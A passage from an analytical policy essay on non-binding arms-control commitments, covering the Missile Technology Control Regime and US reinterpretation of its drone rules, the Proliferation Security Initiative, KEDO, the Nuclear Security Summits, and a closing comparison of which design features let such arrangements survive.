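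An unlicensed sale would break American law, so the manufacturer can't defend it by pointing out that the MTCR is only a political commitment. Companies in the European Union are in a similar position, since the EU bases its common export legislation on the lists of this regime and three others. National law also helps the controls last. A government that loses interest in a political commitment can stop carrying it out, as Russia may have done with parts of the 1991 nuclear initiatives. But an export regulation remains in force until someone changes it, and companies keep applying for licences.

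But these laws restrict the company, and the government can still grant the licence. The MTCR's handbook says that the group takes no licensing decisions (MTCR, 2017). Each government decides for itself how strong a "strong presumption" is, and it can change its mind without asking the other members or altering the guidelines.

### American sanctions on foreign sellers

The United States also uses the annex against foreign companies. NTI calls the country the regime's most ardent participant and notes that it backs the rules with a sanctions law, while other members keep a lower profile. The 1990 law, cited in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020), directs the president to penalise foreign companies and individuals that knowingly trade in annex items for missile programmes in countries outside the regime. For a Category II item, the company loses access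 to American missile technology and related government contracts for two years. For a Category I item, the ban lasts at least two years and covers a much wider range of American exports and contracts. The president can waive the penalties.

US sanctions law generally exempts sales authorised by a government that adheres to the regime, so a country can protect its exporters by joining. The law can also hurt sellers in countries that have not joined. In August 1993 the United States cut off some high-technology exports to China over missile technology sold to Pakistan. China had not joined the regime, but it had agreed the year before to follow the guidelines.

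The sanctions make it harder to judge what the regime achieves by itself. A foreign company may give up a sale because its government accepts the shared list or because the company fears losing American business. Since the sanctions law uses the same list to define the offence, the company would avoid the same sales in either case.

### Programmes that stopped and programmes that went ahead

The standard example of the regime's success is Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina tried to develop with Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s. *Egypt's Missile Programs* (Lewis, Stein and LaFoy, 2016) discusses Egypt's part in the project. Condor II depended heavily on European companies for its technology, so export controls could seriously hinder it. Argentina cancelled it in the early 1990s and then joined the regime.

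This is what one would expect if the controls worked, but Argentina had other reasons to stop. The United States was pressing it hard to end the project, and the Argentine government wanted better relations with Washington and was short of money. Karako names Iraq, South Africa and Brazil as other countries where the regime helped to stem or reverse missile programmes, but he does not separate its effect from other causes, which were large. Iraq lost most of its longer-range missiles through the 1991 Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed. South Africa ended its programme as apartheid was collapsing, after it had given up its nuclear weapons.

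One way to separate the regime's effect from that of American pressure is to trace how missile programmes obtained their parts. If a programme stalled when a supplier refused a component, and resumed only when it found or built a substitute, the refusal probably caused the delay. This method is less useful for explaining why a government cancelled a programme, and it does not show whether the supplier refused because of the regime or because Washington asked it to.

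Another way to separate the effects of American pressure and the regime's rules is to look for a country where the pressure changed and the rules did not, and South Korea comes close. In 1979, eight years before the regime began, the United States limited South Korean missiles to a range of 180 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. It later raised the range limit to 300 kilometres, then to 800 in 2012, and removed it in 2021. South Korea already belonged to the regime in 2012, and its missiles grew as Washington relaxed the bilateral limit, even though the regime's guidelines stayed in place. The bilateral limit was evidently the tighter one. But the regime restricts exports, not what a country builds for itself, and South Korean industry needed much less foreign help than Argentina's did.

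North Korea, Iran and Pakistan all built missiles well above the threshold. According to Lewis and his co-hosts, North Korea based its programme on missiles it had obtained from Egypt. That transfer took place before the regime existed, so North Korea already had missiles to copy by the time members were coordinating their refusals. Ford (2020), then the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, describes North Korea in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as willing to sell to any country that would pay. He also names Chinese entities as the main source of missile equipment for Iran, Pakistan, North Korea and Syria.

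Ford concludes that the worst proliferation has come from countries outside the regime and that its members have shown much more restraint than they would have without it. The first claim is well supported, but it doesn't establish the second. Governments with little interest in selling missiles were more likely to join, so members might have exported less than outsiders anyway. Commerce Department officials reported in 2001 that they rarely approved Category I licences, which is good evidence that the United States observed the rule at the time. But we don't know how many sales it would have approved without the rule.

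The threshold has also been useful in negotiations with non-members. In a discussion published as CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), Karako said it was the basis for deciding which missiles Libya could keep when it gave up its weapons programmes in 2004. The regime has probably made missiles more expensive and slower to build for countries that needed parts from its members. There is much less evidence that it stopped a determined government. Iran and North Korea have since supplied weapons to Russia for the war in Ukraine, and although Russia is a member, the guidelines do not forbid members to buy missiles.

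### How the United States reinterpreted the rule for drones

By the 2010s, armed forces were using large drones for surveillance and air strikes. Many could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, so the presumption of denial applied to them even though few people expected them to carry nuclear weapons. American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

The United States first tried to change the rule through the regime. It presented a paper in 2017 and a proposal in March 2018 to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II items. Over the next two years, officials discussed it at five meetings of technical experts, two meetings of the points of contact and two plenaries. Many members supported it, but Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" for the lack of consensus and hinted that Russia was among them. In July 2020 the Trump administration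 adopted the change as national policy, and two later changes went further:

| Date | Exports affected | Argument for consistency with the guidelines | New treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2020 | Drones with a top speed below 800 km/h | A presumption can be overcome, and each government makes its own decision | As Category II items |
| 3 January 2025 | Some Category I missiles, drones and space launchers, for selected partners | The guidelines allow case-by-case review and do not aim to impede national space programmes | More flexible case-by-case review |
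| 15 September 2025 | Drones in general | Drones resemble crewed aircraft, which the guidelines exclude | As crewed fighter aircraft |

Ford compared the presumption of denial to the presumption of innocence, which evidence can overcome, and thought most members had mistaken it for a prohibition. He was right that a presumption is not a prohibition, but the guidelines also reserve Category I exports for "rare occasions". That phrase is hard to reconcile with a policy that overcomes the presumption in advance for a whole class of drones, even if officials still examine each sale. In January 2021 the Commerce Department wrote the change into its regulations, so the exception reached American companies through national law, as the regime's restrictions had.

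President Biden kept this policy and extended the flexibility to missiles and space launchers in a memorandum signed seventeen days before he left office. The government did not release the full text (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), the government would now support some Category I programmes in partner countries with strong export controls.

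In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen, a former senior non-proliferation official, compares this with the policy in force since 1993. Van Diepen writes that the United States had traditionally refused all Category I exports to non-members and declined to encourage new missile or space-launch programmes, even in member countries. The memorandum relaxed both positions, although the United States would still generally not support military missile programmes in non-member countries.

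In September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports under its general arms transfer policy, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. This is the hardest of the three changes to reconcile with the regime's text. The 2020 policy relied on an exception to the presumption of denial, whereas the 2025 policy treats drones like crewed aircraft, which the guidelines do not cover. The annex, however, explicitly lists drones, including reconnaissance drones.

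Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the State Department told Congress the change would open new markets. The largest known prospective sale was more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones to Saudi Arabia, possibly as part of a $142 billion arms deal. Stone and Catchpole, in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, name the United Arab Emirates and Eastern European countries as other likely buyers, and General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril as manufacturers that would benefit.

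The Reaper is a propeller aircraft that flies much slower than 800 kilometres an hour, so the 2020 policy already covered it. The United States had approved eight of the related MQ-9B for Qatar in March 2025. Karako argues that the 2020 policy achieved little because officials in the State Department's non-proliferation offices, who still believed in the old rule, wrote detailed guidance that added delays and conditions. In his account, this slowed the rule's weakening for five years.

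The regime as a whole did not adopt the American interpretation. Its members had failed to agree on the milder proposal by 2020, and when they updated the annex in April 2024 they changed only a technical note on iron alloys. Individual members could have followed the United States without anyone noticing, because members have rarely disclosed when they think the presumption has been overcome, as Ford complained.

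### Keeping an old rule usable or emptying it

Supporters of the American changes argue that a threshold from 1983 cannot distinguish a slow surveillance drone from a cruise missile. The strict interpretation also sent buyers to other suppliers. *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) lists Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq as American partners that have bought Chinese drones, some after repeated refusals from Washington. Karako adds that China doesn't attach American-style restrictions on how buyers use them. If the buyers will get drones anyway, the United States loses both the sale and the chance to impose conditions when it refuses.

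The risk from the drones themselves may also be modest. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 that played down fears of hostile governments converting drones into cruise missiles. Ford justified acting alone by arguing that a regime that cannot adapt may break. Since one country could block any amendment, the United States had to choose between following a rule it considered obsolete, leaving the regime, and using flexibility in the existing text.

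Some of the competition came from inside the regime, however. Turkey, one of the most successful drone exporters, is a member. Its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kilograms, so the presumption of denial does not apply to it. A member could therefore sell armed drones widely without reinterpreting the guidelines, though not drones as large as the Reaper.

Van Diepen's main objection is that other governments can claim the same discretion. If the United States decides for itself which partners may receive Category I items, Russia could supply a missile to one of its own partners and invoke the same "sole and sovereign judgement". American diplomats could still object that the buyer was dangerous but would find it harder to argue that Russia had broken the rule.

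Van Diepen also thinks the January 2025 policy weakens the case against space-launch programmes in Iran and North Korea. Western governments had opposed these programmes, arguing that a space launcher is essentially a ballistic missile, but the United States now treats the two differently when a friendly non-member wants a launcher.

In a February 2018 speech, before any of these changes, Van Diepen warned that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles. Later events support the warning. The January 2025 policy covered some missiles, and by that September Karako was proposing a strong presumption of approval for missile sales to close allies. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and several other allies. These proposals respond mainly to competition with China and the demand for missiles since Russia's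 invasion of Ukraine, so the drone policy may not have caused them, but it gave their supporters a precedent.

The ban on exporting Category I factories has lasted better than the presumption of denial. Ford promised in 2020 to keep denying factory exports, and the January 2025 policy explicitly excluded complete production facilities. The ban applies "until further notice" and lacks the exception for rare occasions that makes the presumption of denial easier to get around. A government that wanted to export a factory would have to break the rule openly or get the other governments to change it. Even the ban is under some pressure, since Karako wants the United States to help Japan and Australia produce long-range missiles.

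The regime closely fits the definition of erosion. The guidelines remain and the United States still declares its support for them, but American practice has moved far from what most members once understood them to require. American officials still review every drone sale, and Dent and Rumley, who welcome the new policy, want updated non-proliferation standards to accompany it. Those standards would be American policy, though, so a later administration could easily drop them.

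### Russia's veto since 2022

Russia was chairing the regime when it invaded Ukraine, another member, in February 2022. Russia had hosted the plenary in Sochi the previous October, and its ambassador remained chair until Switzerland took over at the October 2022 meeting in Montreux. The meetings continued, with another in Rio de Janeiro a year later, but the invasion made the control list harder to update.

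SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, reported in 2026 that Russia had been vetoing new items in the MTCR and two other export control regimes. It considers this arguably the most serious challenge the regimes face. Negotiations over new items are often slow even without a veto, so Russia is not responsible for every delay. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found that the regimes still made small updates to their lists in 2025. But if the lists can only change slightly, they will gradually stop covering the technology that matters most.

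Because the regimes need consensus to change their lists, governments have started to act outside them. After Russia blocked additions to the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, a growing number of states adopted the proposed controls in national law. The same could happen with missile technology. The consensus rule thus encourages unilateral action in both directions. Governments that want stricter controls add items to their own lists, and the United States, which could not get looser rules for drones, changed how it applied the existing ones.

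Stricter national controls lack some of the advantages of a shared list. The MTCR's no-undercut policy concerns items on the common list, so a country that refuses to export an unlisted material has no assurance that other members will consult it before making the sale. Companies also have to follow different rules in each country.

American interest in export control cooperation has declined too. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and reduced contact with foreign governments. SIPRI suggests that members could reconsider China's stalled application to the MTCR, though it admits that this would be very difficult at present. Membership might bring China, a major exporter, closer to the common rules, but it would also give China a veto.

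Some commentators have proposed new arrangements to replace the regimes, but governments have shown little interest. SIPRI sees this as a sign that the existing regimes still serve a purpose that others cannot. A new group without Russia could update its control list more easily, but Russia would have made no commitment to that group about its own missile exports.

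## Secretariats, contact points and joint exercises

Political commitments need upkeep between meetings, and in many arrangements a permanent staff, called a secretariat, provides it. The secretariat records what governments agreed and why they chose particular words, which matters because diplomats change posts every few years. It also books meetings, circulates papers and explains the rules to new officials and participants. But a secretariat needs a budget, and the OSCE's struggle to approve one shows how easily a single government can delay it.

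The missile regime relies instead on a point of contact in the French foreign ministry. Participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) promise to intercept shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. The PSI has no headquarters, permanent staff or common budget, and relies on joint exercises for much of what a staff would otherwise do. It has nevertheless grown from 11 states in 2003 to 116.

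### From a failed seizure to a statement of principles

In December 2002 a Spanish warship acting on American intelligence stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying missiles from North Korea to Yemen. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) explains that the boarding was legal because the North Korean registry contained no ship of that name. The search party found 15 Scud-type missiles and 15 warheads, but Spain and the United States had no legal basis to seize them. Yemen reversed its earlier position and insisted that it owned the missiles, and the United States released the shipment two days after the boarding.

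Joseph, Koch and colleagues (2009), who helped create the PSI as senior US officials, write in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that the American government's review of this failure led directly to it. President George W. Bush proposed the initiative in Krakow on 31 May 2003. Ten states joined the United States: Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. According to BASIC, a security research group, they met in Madrid in June and Brisbane in July. At their third meeting, in Paris, they agreed on the *Statement of Interdiction Principles*, which they issued on 4 September, just over three months after Bush's proposal.

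They could move this fast partly because the Statement creates no new legal powers. For the same reason, it did not solve the problem that had prompted the United States to act. The Congressional Research Service says it is not clear that the *So San* affair would have ended differently if the PSI had already existed.

### What a state accepts by endorsing the Statement

A state joins by endorsing the Statement, and no other participant has to approve. John Bolton, the American official in charge of the project, called it a "political arrangement" in an interview with Arms Control Today. Endorsing states promise to act against suspect shipments, alone or together, to exchange information about them quickly, and to strengthen their own laws where necessary. They also promise not to carry such cargo themselves. All the specific actions apply only as far as national and international law allow,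 and those limits vary with the location of the cargo. Durkalec (2012), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, sets them out in detail:

| Location of the cargo | What the state promises to do | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Its ports and internal waters | Search suspect ships and seize the cargo | Needs a national law against the cargo, and cannot inspect foreign warships |
| Its territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out | Stop and search suspect ships | Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, and lawyers disagree about whether such a cargo forfeits it |
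| Its contiguous zone, up to 24 nautical miles out | Stop and search suspect ships | Can enforce only customs, tax, immigration and health laws, which hardly reach a ship that is just passing |
| The high seas | Search its own ships, and "seriously consider" letting others do so | Others need its consent, unless the ship has no nationality |
| Its airspace | Make suspect aircraft land, or refuse them passage in advance | A foreign government's aircraft is immune once the state has let it in |

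The Statement does not name target countries or list the goods to stop. Participants in each operation decide which buyers and sellers are "of proliferation concern", and in practice they use the lists of the UN and the export control regimes as a guide to which goods to stop. The missile regime's annex therefore also helps customs officers decide which cargo to hold. Durkalec points out that the vague wording lets participants adapt to new cases but exposes them to accusations of double standards.

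It also makes observance very hard to judge. A government that refuses to let another navy board one of its ships has kept its promise if it seriously considered the request, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The United States has tried to reduce this uncertainty with separate bilateral agreements. By 2018 it had signed 11 with states that register many foreign-owned ships, including the three largest registries, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Under a typical agreement, the flag state has two hours to refuse a boarding.

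### Experts and exercises in place of a staff

The Operational Experts Group is the closest thing the PSI has to a governing body. It grew out of the founders' meetings and had 21 member states by 2012. These states send customs officers, soldiers, police, lawyers, intelligence officials and diplomats, who plan exercises, compare national laws and discuss past operations. The group has no formal chair, so the host of each meeting usually takes the role. If no state volunteers to host, the United States or another member informally approaches one that hasn't hosted for a while.

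This saved money, but it meant that meetings depended on members volunteering to host. The group met three to five times a year at first and only once a year after 2009. Durkalec thinks members' reluctance to host may have been one reason. In May 2009 the United States became the "Focal Point", passing information to all participants and coordinating their activities. It hoped another member would eventually take over, but in 2012 Durkalec could not tell whether any wanted to.

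Participants train newcomers through exercises. In a typical one, officials first work through an invented case around a table. They establish who in each country can order a search, whether its law allows officials to hold the cargo, and what happens to the cargo afterwards. An official who has done this knows whom to call when a real ship is a day away. Crews may then practise searching a ship at sea or in a port, which gives them experience that a secretariat could not provide by explaining the procedure.

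The pace of exercises fell at first. Participants held four in the last three months of 2003, nine in 2004, six in each of the next three years and five in 2008. Joseph and colleagues saw signs of "initiative fatigue" and suggested that governments were losing interest or short of money. The United States hosted 11 of the 40 exercises held in the first six years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative*.

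Six Asia-Pacific states have since made part of the exercise calendar much more regular by taking turns as host. Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States held 11 exercises between 2014 and 2025, missing only 2020. The latest brought experts from 26 countries to Tokyo on 2–4 December 2025, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *APER Joint Statement* (2025). Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces practised off the Boso Peninsula, while Japanese customs officers, police and coastguards ran a port exercise in Tokyo Bay. At the end, New Zealand announced that it would host the next exercise. A formal rule had required the Belgrade review meeting to name the next host too.

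New Zealand hosted Exercise Maru in Auckland in November 2026, as it had promised, with its foreign ministry in the lead. Maritime NZ's *Keeping our ports secure* (2026) describes how the agency ran the port security part with the customs service, the defence force and the port. Smaller regional meetings also continued. In June 2026 the United States and Norway brought more than 60 officials from 13 countries to Oslo, where the US National Defense University ran the table-top exercise, according to INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026). An American institution thus did work that an arrangement's own staff would normally do.

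Record-keeping seems to have suffered more than training. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* page has nothing dated between October 2023 and 14 November 2025, when eight notices appeared at once, some about events held two years earlier. This may only mean that somebody rebuilt the website, but a paid staff would probably have published the notices sooner.

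### The *BBC China*

In 2003 Libya was secretly buying uranium enrichment equipment from the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. One shipment of centrifuge parts, made in Malaysia, left Dubai on the *BBC China*. The CIA learned of the shipment from Urs Tinner, a member of the network it had recruited, according to a book by the journalist Ron Suskind that the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) summarises. In October, after the ship had passed through the Suez Canal, the United States reportedly asked its German owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto. Authorities searched it there and seized the parts.

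Bush administration officials presented the seizure as the PSI's first great success. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had proved its worth by stopping the shipment. Libya decided two months after the seizure to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and Bolton argued that the seizure had played a major part in that decision.

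John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation at the time, disagreed. In 2005 he said the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came from earlier work against the Khan network (Boese, *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*). A foreign official who knew the operation confirmed this. Rice, by then secretary of state, retreated to calling the initiative a "framework for action". Another assistant secretary, Stephen Rademaker, answered that nobody could say whether an interdiction involving several participants was a PSI operation, and that the question did not matter.

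The steps in the interdiction support Wolf's view. The Statement was weeks old when the ship reached Taranto. The intelligence came from an investigation that began before the Statement, the owner was willing to change course, and Italy could search a ship in its own port without any new promise. Germany had also stopped such shipments before the initiative existed. Four founding members (the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy) did work together, and four months of meetings may have made their officials quicker to trust one another. That is a much smaller claim than Rice and Bolton made. Joseph and colleagues still listed the *BBC China* in 2009 as the best-known PSI interdiction.

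### Secret results

Later claims are harder to check. In 2005 Rice credited the United States and ten partners with 11 successful operations in nine months. A year later Joseph, by then an under secretary of state, spoke of roughly two dozen in a year. Neither gave enough detail for anyone outside government to check the figures. According to the Congressional Research Service, a rise in interdictions might reflect better intelligence or more smuggling, and some interdictions might have happened anyway.

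The fullest disclosure came in May 2008, when the US government described five cases to other governments. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* reproduces them. A European government refused an export licence for coolers that Iran could have used in its heavy-water reactor programme. Authorities in other countries stopped steel plates and a rocket-fuel ingredient bound for Iran, and seized missile-testing equipment bound for Syria. In the last case, a government refused to let a Syrian aircraft cross its airspace on the way to North Korea.

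None of the five involved a boarding at sea, and two of the transfers never left the supplier's country. Boese notes that four of the five conflicted with national law or UN resolutions, so states had reason to stop them whether or not they had endorsed the Statement. One American official defined a PSI success as stopping "anything from going to a proliferation destination". By that definition, the initiative gets credit for every suspect cargo its participants stop, including those they would have stopped before it existed.

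Some secrecy is unavoidable because publicity could expose an informant such as Tinner. But participants also hide operations from one another, so American officials said they did not know the total. A secretariat might not help, because governments that won't share such details with each other are unlikely to give them to an international staff.

The better evidence that the initiative has had an effect is indirect. American officials argued that it should be judged by whether participants were becoming more capable, and pointed to boarding agreements and exercises. These changed what governments do, but it is not known whether they stopped weapons programmes from getting parts.

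### Uneven participation and China's absence

The number of endorsers rose quickly and then levelled off. More than 50 states supported the Statement by October 2003, 91 by May 2008 and 98 by September 2010. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) had 116 names in November 2024, and participants gave the same figure in December 2025 and June 2026. Benin, Equatorial Guinea, Ghana, Togo and Zambia recently joined at a single meeting in Marrakesh, according to TASS's *Five more African countries join Proliferation Security Initiative*.

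Endorsing requires little of a state, so the total is a poor measure of how many states take part. The original 11 have hosted a disproportionate share of the activities. The Arms Control Association also criticises the experts' group for being mostly European and North American, with one South American member and no African one. Some participants still lack the laws they would need to hold a suspect cargo, and smugglers can route goods through those states.

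In 2009 Joseph and colleagues named the eight states the initiative most needed to attract: Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Fifteen years later, only Malaysia had joined. China matters most because of its trade and its border with North Korea. Around 2010 it had six of the world's ten busiest ports. A Chinese ship can carry cargo from a Chinese port to North Korea without coming under a participant's authority.

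China's stated objection is that international law may not permit some of the interdictions, and its senior arms control official repeated this when explaining why China would not join (Lanfranco, 2005, in *China Won't Sign On To PSI*). In 2004 China also had the word "interdict" removed from a draft UN resolution on weapons trafficking. Participants answer that they act only within existing law, and the Statement supports them. But they have never published a common view of what the law allows in disputed cases, such as a foreign ship passing through territorial waters. Durkalec explains that this silence lets states with different legal views endorse the same text, but it also gives outsiders grounds for suspicion.

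Politics probably matters as much as law. The United States has used the initiative against trade with Iran, North Korea and Syria but not with India or Pakistan, although both built covert networks to buy nuclear equipment. States outside the initiative sometimes still help. In 2006 American officials described China as helpful on interdictions, according to Arms Control Today.

### Russia's place in the PSI and the Wassenaar Arrangement

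Russia joined the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in 2004 and sat in its Operational Experts Group. In October 2022, eight months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Italy withdrew Russia's invitation to a meeting of the group in Rome. The Russian foreign ministry protested that Russia was as full a member as Italy and that the host had exceeded its authority (TASS's *Moscow protests Italy’s move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting*). The PSI had no appeal procedure and no vote that Russia could withhold. Russia suspended its participation that year, and the exercises continued without it. The PSI's official *Operational Experts Group* page now lists 20 members instead of 21.

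The Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods is more formal. It has a secretariat in Vienna, but its control lists can be changed only by consensus among the 42 participating states, which include both Russia and Ukraine.

The missile regime is a useful comparison because it shares most of Wassenaar's members and its consensus rule but has no secretariat. Both regimes have survived, and Russia has blocked new items in both. A secretariat can prepare a proposal well, but it can't stop a determined government from blocking it. Wassenaar's governments still agreed on modest changes in 2025, covering goods such as lasers and seabed surveying equipment, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

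The secretariat may do more to keep meetings regular. The December 2025 plenary was Wassenaar's 29th in thirty years, whereas the missile regime has skipped three plenaries. The staff also keeps records and helps run briefings for states outside the arrangement. These benefits are modest, and the missile regime has lasted longer without a secretariat.

### The Agreed Framework and KEDO

A commitment can also fail while its staff is still at work. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, a political commitment under which North Korea froze the reactors and the reprocessing plant it could use to make plutonium for weapons. In return, it would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, with a target completion date of 2003.

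The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to carry out their side of the Agreed Framework. It had a headquarters in New York, a professional staff and a building site on North Korea's east coast. Its contract to supply North Korea with reactors was binding in international law, although the Agreed Framework was not. KEDO staff negotiated rules with North Korean officials on transport, communications and the legal protection of foreign workers.

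KEDO could not make its member governments deliver on time. Congress was slow to pay for the oil, and workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. Two months later the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. KEDO's board, on which the governments sat, stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

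The plutonium freeze held for eight years, so the Agreed Framework did have an effect while it lasted. KEDO, the secretariat that served the agreement, continued for more than three years after the agreement collapsed, and its board did not end the reactor project until 2006.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama proposed a summit on nuclear security and called for turning the PSI into a "durable international institution". Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. They wanted to keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The summits had no permanent staff. Host governments organised them, and officials known as sherpas prepared the texts.

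Leaders were expected to bring national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", to the Nuclear Security Summits, and the fixed dates gave them a deadline. Ukraine shipped out the last of its highly enriched uranium days before the Seoul summit. The deadline may have affected only the timing of the removal, but the removal was easy to verify and hard to reverse.

The final summit adopted action plans for five existing bodies, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol, and some participants formed a contact group to keep officials in touch. Russia chose not to attend. The planned end to the series avoided the slow decline common to many meetings. The IAEA had permanent staff to continue the technical work, but it could not get presidents' attention every year or two, as the summits had. Another of the five bodies, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, was co-chaired by the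 United States and Russia and paused its meetings after the invasion of Ukraine. Work handed to an existing body is therefore protected only as long as that body keeps functioning.

### Dependence on the United States

These cases count strongly against the idea that a political commitment needs a secretariat to survive. The missile regime and the PSI have each lasted more than twenty years without one, while KEDO's staff could not save the Agreed Framework. But every arrangement needs someone willing to do the work. In the PSI this has mostly been the United States, which became its Focal Point, supplied trainers and paid many of the costs. In the 2017 budget year, Congress allowed the Defense Department to commit $4 million to it.

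An arrangement that depends on one sponsor is tied to that country's politics. The summits lost their main patron when Obama left office, and the Agreed Framework suffered from disputes between American presidents and Congress. The PSI has done better. It began under Bush and kept American support under both parties. A 2007 law may have helped by requiring the president to include PSI activities in the budget request and to send Congress plans for them. The PSI's modest cost and its focus on Iran and North Korea probably helped more, because they gave later administrations little reason to drop it.

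American leadership also makes the initiative less appealing to some other countries. Critics see it partly as a way for the United States to enforce its own export controls. A neutral staff might have made it easier for India or Indonesia to join, but probably would not have been enough for China.

Nobody has tested whether the PSI could survive an American withdrawal. The other five states in the Asia-Pacific rotation have hosted nine of its 11 exercises, so they could probably continue them without the United States. American intelligence would be much harder to replace. The *So San* and *BBC China* operations both began with American information, as did at least two of the five cases that Washington disclosed in 2008.

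## Whether design or interests explain survival

The Proliferation Security Initiative has no staff or budget of its own and has lasted 23 years. The Iran nuclear deal had daily inspections and a penalty for non-performance, and the United States left it within three years. This suggests that design matters less for survival than whether governments still want the commitment. Ten arrangements allow a rough test:

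| Arrangement | Features | Survival | Observance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentlemen's Agreement, 1908 | Reciprocity, exchange of statistics | Lapsed in 1924 | Good on male labourers | Probably delayed an exclusion law |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Review, staff since the 1990s | Survives | Poor on human rights until the late 1980s; Russia violates it now | Clear on dissidents and Western governments, uncertain on Soviet policy |
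| Stockholm and Vienna Documents, 1986 and 1990 | Verification, staff through the OSCE | Survives, eroded | Inspections from 1987; Russia stopped sharing data in 2023 | Opened exercises to foreign inspectors |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | National law, some reciprocity | Survives, eroded | Strict in the United States at first, looser since 2020 | Probably slowed programmes that needed members' parts |
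| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Reciprocity | Largely in disuse on the Russian side | Full by the United States, unknown for Russia | Probably made Soviet cuts faster and broader |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Reciprocity, verification, staff | Lapsed in 2002–03 | Plutonium freeze held; American side delivered late | Froze plutonium production for eight years |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | National law, staff | Survives | Hard to judge, since each government issues its own licences | Not established |
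| Proliferation Security Initiative, 2003 | Exercises | Survives | Hard to judge, since the wording is loose | Better-trained officials; unknown on weapons programmes |
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 | Review | Ended as planned in 2016 | Some pledges kept, as by Ukraine | At least on the timing of removals |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Reciprocity, verification | Lapsed in steps from 2018 | Good until the United States left | Large cuts in Iran's enrichment |

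### Testing each feature

A feature is necessary for survival if no arrangement survives without it, and sufficient if every arrangement that has it survives. One counterexample is enough to refute either claim:

| Feature | Survives without it | Lapsed despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Proliferation Security Initiative | Iran deal |
| Review meetings | Proliferation Security Initiative | No clear case |
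| Verification | Missile regime | Iran deal |
| National law | Helsinki Final Act | No case |
| Secretariat | Missile regime | Agreed Framework |
| Joint exercises | Wassenaar Arrangement | No case |

None of the six features is necessary. Reciprocity, verification and a secretariat are not sufficient even together, since the Agreed Framework had all three and still collapsed. The other features lack a clear counterexample mainly because few arrangements had them. Only the Helsinki process and the summits relied on review meetings, and the summits' leaders had planned to end them. Both export control regimes that work through national law survive, but national law did not guarantee observance, because the United States also used its own regulations to relax the rule on drones. A national law can also end a commitment, as the Immigration Act did in 1924.

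Ten cases can't support much more than this. Six features that are either present or absent allow 64 combinations, most of which never occurred. The cases are also well-known arrangements, chosen because each shows some feature clearly, so promises that governments forgot within a year are missing. The cases aren't independent either, since the United States took part in all ten and Moscow in eight. Finally, a counterexample refutes only a strict rule, so verification could still make commitments more likely to survive on average even though it didn't save the one with Iran.

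The table suggests that the commitments that last are not necessarily the ones that change behaviour. The two that most clearly changed behaviour, the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal, both lapsed within a decade. There is weaker evidence that the five surviving commitments had an effect. Each survivor has at least 35 participants, whereas the four commitments that lapsed or fell into disuse had between two and seven states. In a small bargain, one government's exit can remove whatever the others were getting in return. By contrast, the Proliferation Security Initiative's exercises continued when Russia suspended its participation.

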